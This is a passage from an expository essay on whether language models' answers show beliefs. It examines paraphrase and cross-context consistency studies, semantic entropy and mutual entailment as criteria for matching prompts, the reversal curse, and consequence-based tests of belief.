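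The 25.8% figure probably reflects the prompts as much as the models. One Wikidata5m prompt reads "Mary Good has relation 'award received' to", and its paraphrase reads "Mary Lowe Good has relation 'winner of' to". The paraphrase changes the name as well as the relation, and a rational reader could doubt that the two names belong to one person, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus. Good also won more than one award, so a model could answer each prompt correctly but differently and count as inconsistent.

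Hase and colleagues list several such problems themselves. The alternative names for J. R. R. Tolkien included "Mabel Suffield", his mother's name. In zsRE, one paraphrase of "What did Gifford Pinchot die of?" was "What disease did Gifford Pinchot have?", although a person may have many diseases and die of only one.

### More recent measurements

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They then put all six wordings to 34 models, keeping the four answer options in their original order and always taking the top token. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for about 70–85% of the questions. They gave three different answers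 for 1.6% to 4.8% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and four for fewer than 1%.

These averages combine two kinds of model. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they understand little of the question, though they say this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also wrong so often. On each of the six benchmarks, four of the weakest models had identical accuracy, between 22% and 27%. This would happen if each of them chose the same option number every time, which could explain why they were both consistent and often wrong.

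The strongest models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may well be steadier. But the conflicts that Faghih and colleagues found in 2026 suggest the problem persists.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question exactly as it is and change what comes before it. They call their measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3. A language model writes sentences that are on the same broad topic as the question but shouldn't affect its answer. For example, an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow the sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." The researchers sample 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences, and then calculate:

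$$C3 = 1 - D(P, P')$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of answers to the plain question, $P'$ is the distribution when the sentences are added, and $D$ is a distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. C3 compares whole distributions, so a tiny shift in probability doesn't count as a reversal, as it can in a test that looks only at the top token.

Wu and colleagues then checked how well the score predicts whether an answer is correct. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, C3 had an average AUROC of 0.917 across 16 models, compared with 0.841 for consistency under paraphrase. On high-school statistics questions, the figures were 0.597 and 0.547, so neither method was much better than guessing.

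A third method in the comparison repeated the original prompt and checked how often the answers agreed. It had an AUROC of 0.861 on SVAMP and beat paraphrasing on all six benchmarks. If rewording filtered out accidents of phrasing and left the model's real view, we would expect it to do better than repetition. Wu and colleagues think it did worse partly because the language model that writes the paraphrases sometimes changes the question by mistake. When that happens, a different answer may be correct for the new question.

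This is reasonable evidence that machine-written paraphrases add noise, but it doesn't show that C3 is a better test of belief, because a model can firmly believe something false. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models answered incorrectly but consistently, and every such case counts against a method that uses consistency to predict correctness.

C3 also depends on the added sentences being neutral. The researchers compared accuracy on the statistics questions with and without these sentences and found no systematic change across 26 models. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every sentence is neutral. A sentence that helps on one question could offset a sentence that misleads on another.

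### Who decides that two wordings match?

The main objection to the rewording criterion is that it is circular. It is supposed to determine when two prompts ask about the same proposition, but a researcher who applies it must first identify paraphrases, which requires already knowing when two sentences mean the same thing.

This circularity is a serious problem if the model's own answers are the evidence that the prompts match. But if competent speakers agree, without seeing those answers, that two questions mean the same, a conflict between the answers is still informative.

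Lunardi and colleagues come close to doing this, since they checked their paraphrases mainly by looking at how the models responded. As they added wordings, the number of different answers rose steadily, which they took as a sign that the paraphrases were varied but faithful. However, the number of different answers can never fall as prompts are added, so a list of unrelated questions would pass the same check. They also found that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. This match is somewhat better evidence, but it would also occur if both sets contained the same proportion of faulty paraphrases. They left manual checks for future work.

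Elazar and colleagues did ask people whether the ParaRel paraphrases were paraphrases, and they agreed in 95.5% of cases. Alhetelah and Ahmad relied on one person, who read all 1,000 of their paraphrases and adjusted about 7%. Their published example shows that one reader can miss changes in meaning. The original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could think free tuition would be fair without thinking that governments ought to provide it, and rent is a financial burden even for a student who pays no fees. Different answers from a model may therefore be reasonable.

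Even careful checkers may agree on something looser than sameness of meaning. For *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases for 1,000 reasoning problems. One of the researchers checked every paraphrase, and on a sample of 100, four checkers reached a high kappa of 0.81. But they were judging whether a paraphrase kept the logic of the problem. In one problem, a man stands at a grocery checkout, and the model must decide whether a further fact makes it more likely that he is smiling. The researchers accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". It serves the same purpose in the problem, but a man can get a discount without a coupon, so the sentences express different propositions on every view in the previous section that includes propositions.

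The results also depend on who writes the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues compared human paraphrases with machine-made ones that they had also checked by hand. Their models were more consistent on the machine-made ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases varied more in vocabulary and grammar. A study that relies on machine-made paraphrases could therefore overstate consistency because the rewordings are too mild, or understate it because some of them change the question.

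The cheapest option is to have another model check the pairs. Srikanth and colleagues tried models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found them too strict for their purpose. The checker may also make the same mistakes as the model under test. "The Tabaci River is a tributary of the River Leurda" and "The Leurda River is a tributary of the River Tabaci" contain the same words but mean different things. If both models overlook the reversal, the checker wrongly approves the pair, the tested model gives the same answer twice, and its score goes up. Having people check a sample of the verdicts, as Faghih and colleagues did, gives some protection against this.

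### Letting the tested model write the paraphrase

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, avoid some of these difficulties by having the tested model write the second version of the question itself. They call the result multisense consistency, borrowing loosely from Frege's notion of sense. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Put a question to the model.
2. Ask the same model to paraphrase the question or translate it into another language.
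3. Put the new version to the model.
4. Check whether the two answers mean the same, so that "yes" in English matches "ja" in German.

When a model paraphrases a question, it treats the two versions as equivalent. If it then answers them differently, it is inconsistent by its own standard, and it no longer matters much whether the researcher would have judged the questions the same.

This fits Kripke's puzzle rather well. Pierre would not translate "Londres est jolie" as "London is pretty", because he doesn't know that Londres is London. He would probably leave the name as it is and go on agreeing that Londres is pretty. The method would not find a contradiction in his beliefs that he has no way of noticing.

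Ohmer and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. To allow for sampling noise, they also asked the English questions twice in identical words. For questions about medallists in Olympic downhill skiing, the answers agreed 88.9% of the time when the wording was identical but only 61.5% of the time when the model had paraphrased the question. Noise can't explain most of that gap. In nearly all the conflicts in that set, the model named different athletes.

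Poor paraphrasing could explain some of the inconsistency, so the researchers asked native speakers to check the reworded question templates and task instructions. The speakers found them largely correct and faithful in meaning. The model was worse at translating spelled-out numbers, and it translated only 81% of the arithmetic problems correctly into Swedish, but its answers conflicted considerably more often than its translations failed. On standard language benchmarks, the researchers also replaced the model's translations of the test material with existing reference translations. Consistency fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 percentage points. The model therefore treated its own translations as slightly closer to the originals than the reference translations, as the method assumes.

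Some conflicts seem to come from the model misunderstanding the task. In one benchmark, the model had to say whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Consistency was 57.9% when the researchers translated only the instructions into German, and 88.5% when they translated only the sentences. Someone who looked only at the final answers might conclude that the model had no stable view about the sentences, when the larger problem was how it interpreted the instructions.

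Ohmer and colleagues also point out that a repeated mistake is better evidence of a shared belief than a repeated correct answer. A model could learn the right answer separately from English and German texts, but it is less likely to learn the same error twice. If it says in both languages that the capital of Morocco is Marrakesh, when it is Rabat, the two answers probably have a common source. GPT-3.5 was always less consistent on questions it got wrong, and the difference was larger than repetition alone would produce. The researchers infer that it had learned many of its right answers separately for each form of the question. The higher consistency on correct answers, which Hase and colleagues also found, is therefore weaker evidence of a shared belief than it first appears.

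One limit of this method is that writing a paraphrase on request isn't quite the same as judging that two questions are equivalent. A model might paraphrase by habit and never apply that ability when answering. Another limit is that the model generates its own test questions, and the test is easy if it changes only a word or two. GPT-3.5's rewordings tended to stay close to the English originals. For one reading-comprehension benchmark, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the question instead of paraphrasing it, and the researchers had to drop those results.

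### People also respond to wording

If belief strictly required paraphrase invariance, people would often fail to meet the requirement. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22% chose it. However, the experiment measured choices, and a choice can change because of how an outcome feels, without any change in belief.

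Support theory deals with judgements of probability, which are closer to belief. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, $s$, which stands for the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that $A$ holds rather than $B$ is:

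$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to increase its support. Suppose "death from natural causes" has a support of 3 and "death from unnatural causes" has a support of 2. The judged probability of a natural death is then 3/5, or 60%. The longer description "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" refers to the same event but might have a support of 4, which would raise the probability to 4/6, or 67%. Listing the unnatural causes instead would lower the probability of a natural death. Tversky and Koehler report that experiments confirm the theory's main predictions.

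The formula implies that the probabilities people assign to two exhaustive alternatives add up to 1. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, and proposed a revised theory. Their results count against that part of the original theory, but not against the idea that descriptions matter.

One response is that people lack a single degree of belief in many of the events they judge. Another is to treat invariance as a matter of degree, as Hase and colleagues do when they say that belief-likeness comes in degrees. Support theory is also a weaker argument against the rewording criterion than it may seem. "Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" are logically equivalent because they cover the same deaths, but they may not be paraphrases, since only the second mentions heart disease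 and cancer. A person could give different estimates for these two phrases and still give the same answer to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra".

### When the wording is evidence

A changed answer can also be reasonable, because the wording of a question may give the listener information. In 2003, the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued that people tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and "half full" if it used to be empty. The choice of phrase therefore gives a listener information about the glass's history, even though both phrases describe the same level of water. Similarly, someone who asks "Is it false that Canberra is the capital?" may have a reason to doubt that it is. The same issue arises in tests that use different wording for decisions with equal payoffs.

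Language models learn from human writing, in which wording correlates with who is speaking and what they already know, so it would be surprising if a model ignored this information. How far the information should move an answer depends on how confident the model was beforehand. By Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a certain wording is three times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, it divides the odds by three. A model that was 99% confident goes from odds of 99 to 1 to odds of 33 to 1, or about 97%, and should still answer "yes". A model that was 60% confident goes from 1.5 to 1 to 0.5 to 1, or about 33%, and should change its answer to "no".

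It is reasonable to expect a firm belief about an ordinary fact, such as the capital of Australia, to survive any faithful paraphrase, but less reasonable to expect this of a hunch or an opinion about university fees. Models tend to answer more consistently across rewordings when they are right. This could be because they are more confident in those cases and treat wording as weak evidence. But random noise would produce the same pattern, because a small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when the model was almost evenly split between the options.

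A researcher could try to separate the two by telling the model that a computer program picked the wording at random. The wording is then not evidence about the person asking, so a model that had been treating it as evidence should give the same answer to every version. If its answers still change, the changes need another explanation.

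## Can mutual entailment settle whether two prompts match?

Anyone who tests a model's belief by rewording a prompt needs a way to decide whether two wordings say the same thing. Under one proposal, mutual entailment, two sentences make the same claim if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" pass this test. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia has a capital" fail it, because the first entails the second but the second would still be true if the capital were Sydney.

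Mutual entailment seems to avoid the circularity of paraphrase, since it relies on what follows from what and not on a prior sense of sameness. It also has the three properties needed to sort sentences into groups, which Liu (2025) lists in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*: every text matches itself, a match holds in both directions, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C (transitivity). Liu defines two texts as matching when one is true if and only if the other is. This definition works only if it means that the two couldn't differ in truth, which is presumably why Liu also calls matching texts logically equivalent. Otherwise, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would match "Eagles are birds", because both happen to be true.

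### Grouping answers automatically

In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) turned mutual entailment into an algorithm. They wanted to know when to trust a model's answer, rather than to study belief, and they argued that a model is uncertain in an important sense only if its answers vary in meaning. A model that alternates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain in this sense, because both answers mean the same thing.

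To judge entailment, they used a language-inference model. This is a fairly small model that reads two texts and labels them "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if they conflict, and "neutral" otherwise. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to one question. Ten were usually enough.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group, once in each direction.
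4. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
5. Continue until every answer is in a group.

In each comparison, the language-inference model receives the question along with the answers, because "Paris." entails nothing on its own. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it means that Paris is the capital of France.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. For a question $x$, let $p(c \mid x)$ be the total probability of all the answers in group $c$. Then:

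$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

The result is 0 if every answer is in one group, and it grows as the answers spread over more groups. Companies often don't reveal the probabilities of their models' answers, in which case researchers can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) examines this version in detail.

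Suppose a model gives four answers to the question about France: "Paris", "It is Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon". If the first three form one group, the groups have three members and one, and the entropy is:

$$-(0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) \approx 0.56$$

The entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the language-inference model puts "Paris, France" in its own group because that answer also names the country, the groups have two, one and one members, and the entropy rises to 1.04 nats. The measured uncertainty almost doubles, although the four answers are the same.

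In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments, grouping answers by meaning made it slightly easier to predict which were correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy, which is computed over these groups, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for length-adjusted entropy over the individual wordings. On CoQA, where the model answers from a passage of text, the figures were 0.77 and 0.75.

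### From answers to prompts

This algorithm groups answers to a single question. It doesn't compare questions, and it can't do so directly, because a question is neither true nor false and so entails nothing in the ordinary sense. To compare prompts, a researcher has to add a step and turn each question, together with an answer, into a statement:

| Prompt | Answer | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | "Yes" | Canberra is the capital of Australia. |
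| "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" | "No" | It is not false that Canberra is the capital of Australia. |
| "Which city is the capital of Australia?" | "Canberra" | The capital of Australia is Canberra. |
| "In which city does Australia's federal parliament sit?" | "Canberra" | Australia's federal parliament sits in Canberra. |

The three statements about the capital entail one another, assuming a country has only one capital. The statement about parliament doesn't entail them, and they don't entail it.

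The researcher should choose the answers in this table, not copy them from the model under test. If a model says "yes" to the question about Canberra and "Sydney" to "Which city is the capital of Australia?", the resulting statements contradict each other. This suggests that the answers conflict, but it doesn't determine whether the questions match, which depends on which answers would have agreed.

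Open questions cause a further difficulty. Answering "Canberra" to "Which city is the capital of Australia?" is equivalent to answering "yes" to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" But "Sydney" is not equivalent to "no", because someone who rejects Canberra might favour Melbourne. A strict rule would require every answer to one question to have an equivalent answer to the other. The two questions would then fail to match, as they do on Yalcin and Hoek's view that belief is relative to questions. A more lenient rule would match the prompts only for a particular claim, such as that Canberra is the capital. The lenient rule seems better for belief attribution, which is usually about one claim at a time, but the researcher must then specify the claim.

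### When the judgements are wrong

Mutual entailment is transitive, but a language-inference model makes mistakes, so its judgements may not be. In the example about Paris, suppose the model matches "It is Paris" with both "Paris" and "Paris, France", but doesn't match "Paris" with "Paris, France". The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of a group, so the grouping depends on the order in which the answers arrive. If "It is Paris" comes first, the other two join it, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If "Paris" comes first, "It is Paris" joins it but "Paris, France" starts a new group, and the entropy is 1.04 nats.

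Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it was rarely noticeable in practice. They hand-labelled 300 samples from each of their two question sets, and their language-inference model classified 92.7% correctly on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. But four answers make six pairs, and if errors were independent, a model with 92.7% accuracy would get all six right only about 63% of the time. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61%.

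McCabe and colleagues compared models' whole groupings of answers with a person's. They had GPT-4 Turbo generate questions that each have several acceptable answers, giving it "Name a continent on Earth" as an example. A human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one acceptable answer, which left 131, and the researchers sampled 100 answers to each from GPT-4o mini. One person then sorted the answers by meaning. Where that person found more than one meaning, a language-inference model agreed with them on 85% of pairs, and GPT-4o mini as the judge agreed on 84%. Where the person put every answer in a single group, the figures were 89% and 80%. In those cases a model can only err by separating answers that belong together, so the language-inference model wrongly separated 11% of pairs and GPT-4o mini 20%. GPT-4o mini did better on another measure of similarity between groupings,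 so neither model was clearly better overall. With only one annotator, it is also hard to know how many of the disagreements are mistakes.

One remedy is to use all the judgements together rather than rely on a group's first member. Liu treats each judgement as a link between two texts that appears with one probability if they match and another if they don't, then uses spectral clustering to find the groups that best fit the links. Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the estimated entropy approaches the entropy of the true groups as the number of texts grows. This works for random errors, but if a language-inference model regularly separated long answers from short ones, links between them would be consistently missing, and adding more texts wouldn't correct this.

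### Same answer, different amount of detail

Mutual entailment regularly has trouble matching short answers with long ones. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, sampled 20 answers to each of many factual questions, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. In their example, the short answer to who wrote *The Origin of Species* is "Charles Darwin", and the long one adds that he published it in 1859. A language-inference model gave the 1,000 pairs an average entailment probability of only 0.29 across both directions.

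The language-inference model is correct about the Darwin pair, because Darwin's having written the book doesn't entail that he published it in 1859. Hoche and colleagues count the low score as a failure of the model, since both answers name the right author, but the score also reflects a criterion that is too strict for the purpose. The model does misapply that criterion in other cases. When the researchers paired a full-sentence answer with the bare reference answer, as in "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", the average score was 0.27. These low scores are compatible with the high accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues reported, because the TriviaQA answers were mostly a word or a short phrase.

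Measuring general similarity instead of entailment has the opposite fault, because it can rate contradictory texts as nearly identical. Hoche and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 correct answers so that only the key fact changed, for instance by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. They then compared each original with its rewrite using a sentence encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the topics are similar. The contradictory pairs had an average similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical.

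Researchers have proposed factual equivalence relative to a question, under which two answers match if they answer the question in the same way, whatever else they mention. They taught an encoder this relation using triplets of answers to the same question, two correct and one incorrect, training it to place the correct ones close together and the incorrect one further away. After training, the average similarity was 0.80 for the long and short answers and 0.45 for the contradictory answers.

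They then put the new encoder into seven existing methods for scoring uncertainty and tested each on 18 combinations of a model and a question set. The encoder improved 120 of the 126 results. For semantic entropy, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.61 to 0.73. Most of the gain seems to come from training the encoder, not from showing it the question. With one scoring method, the AUROC was 0.679 before training, 0.742 after training on the answers alone, and 0.759 when the encoder also saw the question.

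These are good results for detecting errors but weaker evidence about sameness of meaning. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, which is false for "Name a continent on Earth". A comparison can also predict errors better without agreeing more closely with people about which answers are the same. The researchers report that the encoder gave two versions of "The capital of France is Madrid" a similarity of 0.98, so it can also group false statements, but this is a single example.

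A more basic limitation is that factual equivalence takes a question as given, so it can't determine whether two prompts ask the same question. A researcher could choose a question, such as which city is Australia's capital, and check whether the replies to several prompts imply the same answer, even if one reply is a travel itinerary. But the matching criterion was supposed to determine whether the prompts share a question, and here the researcher has to choose the question first.

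Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, still use entailment but require it in only one direction. They take the higher of the two entailment scores, so "Paris" matches a reply that names Paris and describes its long history. They also average a new answer's scores over all the members of a group, which makes the result less dependent on one comparison. Compared with Kuhn and colleagues' method, their method raised the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a system discards those it is least sure of, with mean gains of about 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from accepting one-way entailment.

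If two statements match whenever one entails the other, matching isn't transitive, even if every entailment judgement is correct. "Darwin wrote it and published it in 1859" and "Darwin wrote it and published it in 1871" both entail "Darwin wrote it", so each matches the short answer, but they contradict each other. Grouping all three makes sense if the question is who wrote the book, but not if it is when the book came out. One-way entailment is therefore too loose a test of sameness, although a one-way consequence can still be evidence that someone holds a belief.

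### Which background facts are allowed?

Most of these difficulties could disappear if the right background facts were available. Let $K$ be a set of facts that a researcher takes for granted. Two statements $A$ and $B$ then match relative to $K$ if:

$$K, A \models B \quad \text{and} \quad K, B \models A$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails". If $K$ includes the fact that Darwin published the book in 1859, the short answer about him entails the long one. If $K$ includes the fact that Australia's parliament sits in the national capital, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's federal parliament sits in Canberra" entail each other, so the two prompts match.

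The difficulty is deciding which background facts to include in $K$. If $K$ contains both $A$ and $B$, they entail each other trivially, so a researcher who allowed every known fact would match every pair of known truths. With no background facts, "The cup is right of the dog" and "The dog is left of the cup" wouldn't match, since the inference relies on how right and left are related. A natural compromise is to allow facts about the meanings of words and exclude facts about the world, though Quine doubted that anyone could draw that line in a principled way. For example, "A country has only one capital" sounds like part of what "capital" means, but South Africa has three.

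Another option is to let $K$ be whatever the tested model believes. If it believes that parliament sits in the capital, then answering "Canberra" to one prompt and "Sydney" to the other is inconsistent given that belief. This seems the fairest rule for judging whether a model is inconsistent, but finding out what it believes about parliaments takes more prompts, and we would have to decide whether those match too.

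Choosing $K$ carefully doesn't help with mathematics. Mutual entailment treats all necessary truths as the same proposition, as does the view of propositions as sets of possible worlds. By this test, a model that accepts "7 + 5 = 12" and denies "There are infinitely many primes" would contradict itself about a single proposition.

A language-inference model would probably label this pair "neutral", as most people would. That label is more sensible, but it means the model isn't measuring logical entailment. It applies a narrower standard learned from its training examples, and we can only test whether that standard is good by comparing the model's labels with human judgements. A study of mathematical questions needs something besides entailment to match its prompts, such as the check by Faghih and colleagues that two questions ask for the same information.

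If the narrower standard counts only obvious entailments, the resulting groups could depend on the order in which prompts are compared, even if the judge never makes a mistake, because obvious equivalence isn't transitive. $A$ may be obviously equivalent to $B$, and $B$ to $C$, while the step from $A$ to $C$ takes some thought. A long enough chain of obvious steps can amount to a difficult proof.

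In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) argue that something inside a model counts as a belief only if it is reasonably coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is rephrased. They imagine measuring very different beliefs in "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", and say that we wouldn't know what to make of such a model. Whether these two sentences entail each other depends on which background facts are assumed.

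The sentences are not paraphrases, though their expectation is reasonable. "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" is weaker, because it leaves open that the numbers are equal. The difference matters if we replace seven with Ann's height and two with Ben's. "Ann is taller than Ben" entails "Ben is no taller than Ann", but if they are the same height, only the second is true. Someone who knows that Ben is no taller, but suspects that they may be equally tall, should accept the second sentence and not the first.

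The two sentences about numbers entail each other only given the arithmetical fact that seven and two are different numbers. They match if the background facts include arithmetic; otherwise, the entailment runs only one way. Probabilities make the rule more exact, because a coherent believer gives $B$ at least as high a probability as $A$ whenever $A$ entails $B$. So 70% for "Ann is taller than Ben" and 90% for "Ben is no taller than Ann" is coherent, but the reverse is not. For seven and two, a model with accurate arithmetic should give both sentences probabilities near 100%. A large gap in either direction would suggest a problem, which could be poor arithmetic, a misreading of "smaller than or equal to", or an unstable belief.

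### The reversal curse

In the cases so far, two sentences match by logic or by intuition, but not by both. Language models can also treat two sentences differently when they match by both. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in a paper of that name. A model that learns a fact in one order often can't retrieve it in the other. For example, a model might learn from its training text that Daphne Barrington, a fictional person, is the director of *A Journey through Time*, but fail to name her when asked who directed it.

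"Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*" and "The director of *A Journey through Time* is Daphne Barrington" entail each other. But *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". "An eagle is a bird" doesn't entail "A bird is an eagle", so a model is right not to reverse it. A fair test has to use the proper inverse relation, such as "was directed by" for "directed".

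Ordinary training still produced the failure even when the inverses were valid. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) showed models many facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible, and showed other facts in one order only. When asked for those other facts in the opposite order, models with standard next-token training scored close to 0%.

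*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to the left-to-right order in which models learn and produce text, rather than a lack of understanding that the two orders are equivalent. Its controlled study separated word order from an understanding of inverse relations, and it reports that training on both orders largely removes the problem. This fits a broader pattern that Coda-Forno and colleagues mention. Models use facts in the prompt quite flexibly, but are much less flexible with facts they learned in training.

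Different training methods can also help. Xu Pan and colleagues published one in 2025 in which the model reads a sentence with some words blanked out and learns to produce the complete sentence. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that this method raised the accuracy of Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from near zero to 45%. Accuracy fell back to 0% when they never blanked out the name the model would later have to supply.

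They then looked inside the models that had succeeded. If a model stored one fact that it could use in both directions, its internal activations for the two orders should have something distinctive in common. They found little sign of this. In the Gemma model, a simple classifier given the difference between two facts' activations couldn't tell whether the facts were reversals of each other or unrelated. The researchers infer that the model probably stores two separate entries. This inference is tentative because they used small models and looked only for simple linear relationships. But if they are right, a model can give matching answers to two equivalent prompts without drawing both answers from the same stored belief.

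The reversal curse also persists in much larger models, in a milder form. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the part of the fact that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asks for the part that comes earlier. In their example, a model can say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but can't say which famous band played its first gig there. Models had more trouble with reverse questions than with direct ones, except when they could choose from four options.

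This suggests that the models had the information but couldn't retrieve it. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, and especially helped with reverse questions. Similarly, in Elga and Rayo's example, someone can recognise the word "dreamt" immediately and still fail to think of it.

Calderon and colleagues nonetheless say that a model knows a fact only if it usually answers correctly on all four of their open questions, two in each direction. That definition is sensible for people who want reliable answers, but it is too demanding as a test of belief because it counts a failure to retrieve a name against the belief. Whether the failure is a contradiction also depends on its form. A model that says it doesn't know which band played at the Boardwalk hasn't denied anything, whereas one that names a different band has contradicted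 what it says about Oasis.

A better comparison would include both names in both prompts: "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and "Was the Boardwalk club where Oasis played their first gig?" The model then only has to answer yes or no, without recalling either name. If it reliably says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, a forgotten name can't explain the difference.

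## Do the consequences of a belief count as tests of it?

The consequence criterion uses questions such as "Do eagles lay eggs?" to test the belief that eagles are birds. These tests are useful because a model can learn to repeat a claim in many wordings without using it for anything else, and testing more wordings won't reveal this.

Studies that use consequence tests often fail to distinguish two claims. One is that "Do eagles lay eggs?" asks about the same proposition as "Are eagles birds?" The other is that it asks about a different proposition, and that the answer is evidence of whether the model believes that eagles are birds.

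The second claim is much easier to defend. "Eagles are birds" and "Eagles are reptiles" both suggest that eagles lay eggs. If a consequence were the same proposition as the belief behind it, these two sentences would express the same proposition, but they can't both be true. A person can also believe that eagles are birds without knowing how birds reproduce.

The difference affects how much a wrong answer should count. Suppose a test relies on three background beliefs and one step of reasoning, and a model that holds the main belief has an independent 90% chance of getting each of the four right. It passes $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. Suppose a model without the belief passes 20% of the time for other reasons. By Bayes's rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model holds the belief by 0.66/0.20, or 3.3. A failure multiplies them by 0.34/0.80, or 0.43, so a researcher who began at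 even odds should still give the belief a 30% chance, whereas under the first claim the same failure would count as denying the belief.

### From BeliefBank to ripple effects

BeliefBank, the memory system that Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, stores a model's yes-or-no answers together with weighted rules that connect them, such as "if something is a bird, it lays eggs". When the answers break a rule, a solver searches for the repair with the lowest total penalty, adding a penalty for every rule it leaves broken and every answer it overturns. The system therefore treats a consequence as evidence. When "eagles are birds" clashes with "eagles don't lay eggs", the solver may overturn either answer or tolerate an exception to the rule.

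Hase and colleagues tested entailment in two directions. If $A$ entails $B$, a model that accepts $A$ should accept $B$. By the contrapositive, a model that rejects $B$ should reject $A$. Their small models did well on the first test and much worse on the second.

However, both tests count the same mistake, accepting $A$ while rejecting $B$. Suppose a model accepts both sentences in 80 pairs out of 100, accepts only $A$ in 10, accepts only $B$ in 8 and rejects both in 2. It scores 80/90, or 89%, on the first test and 2/12, or 17%, on the second. Such a gap can arise because a model accepts most sentences, so it is weak evidence that the model reasons better in one direction.

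Later researchers used consequences to check whether editing one fact in a model also changes related answers. They call these changes ripple effects. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of an edit to "Paris is the capital of France". The related statements are "The capital of France is Paris", a restatement, and "Paris belongs to France", a consequence. The survey reports that methods that directly edit a model's internal numbers averaged under 50% on a 2023 benchmark of ripple effects. Failures were especially common on tasks that involved logical generalisation or combining facts, which suggests that the edits failed to reach other beliefs rather than other wordings. The average alone can't show this because it covers both kinds of question.

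### Neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, separate restatements from other questions deliberately. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time and had a language model write questions about the correct answer to each. The questions were of three kinds:

- Entity prerequisite: a yes-or-no question about an attribute of the correct answer, such as where a city is.
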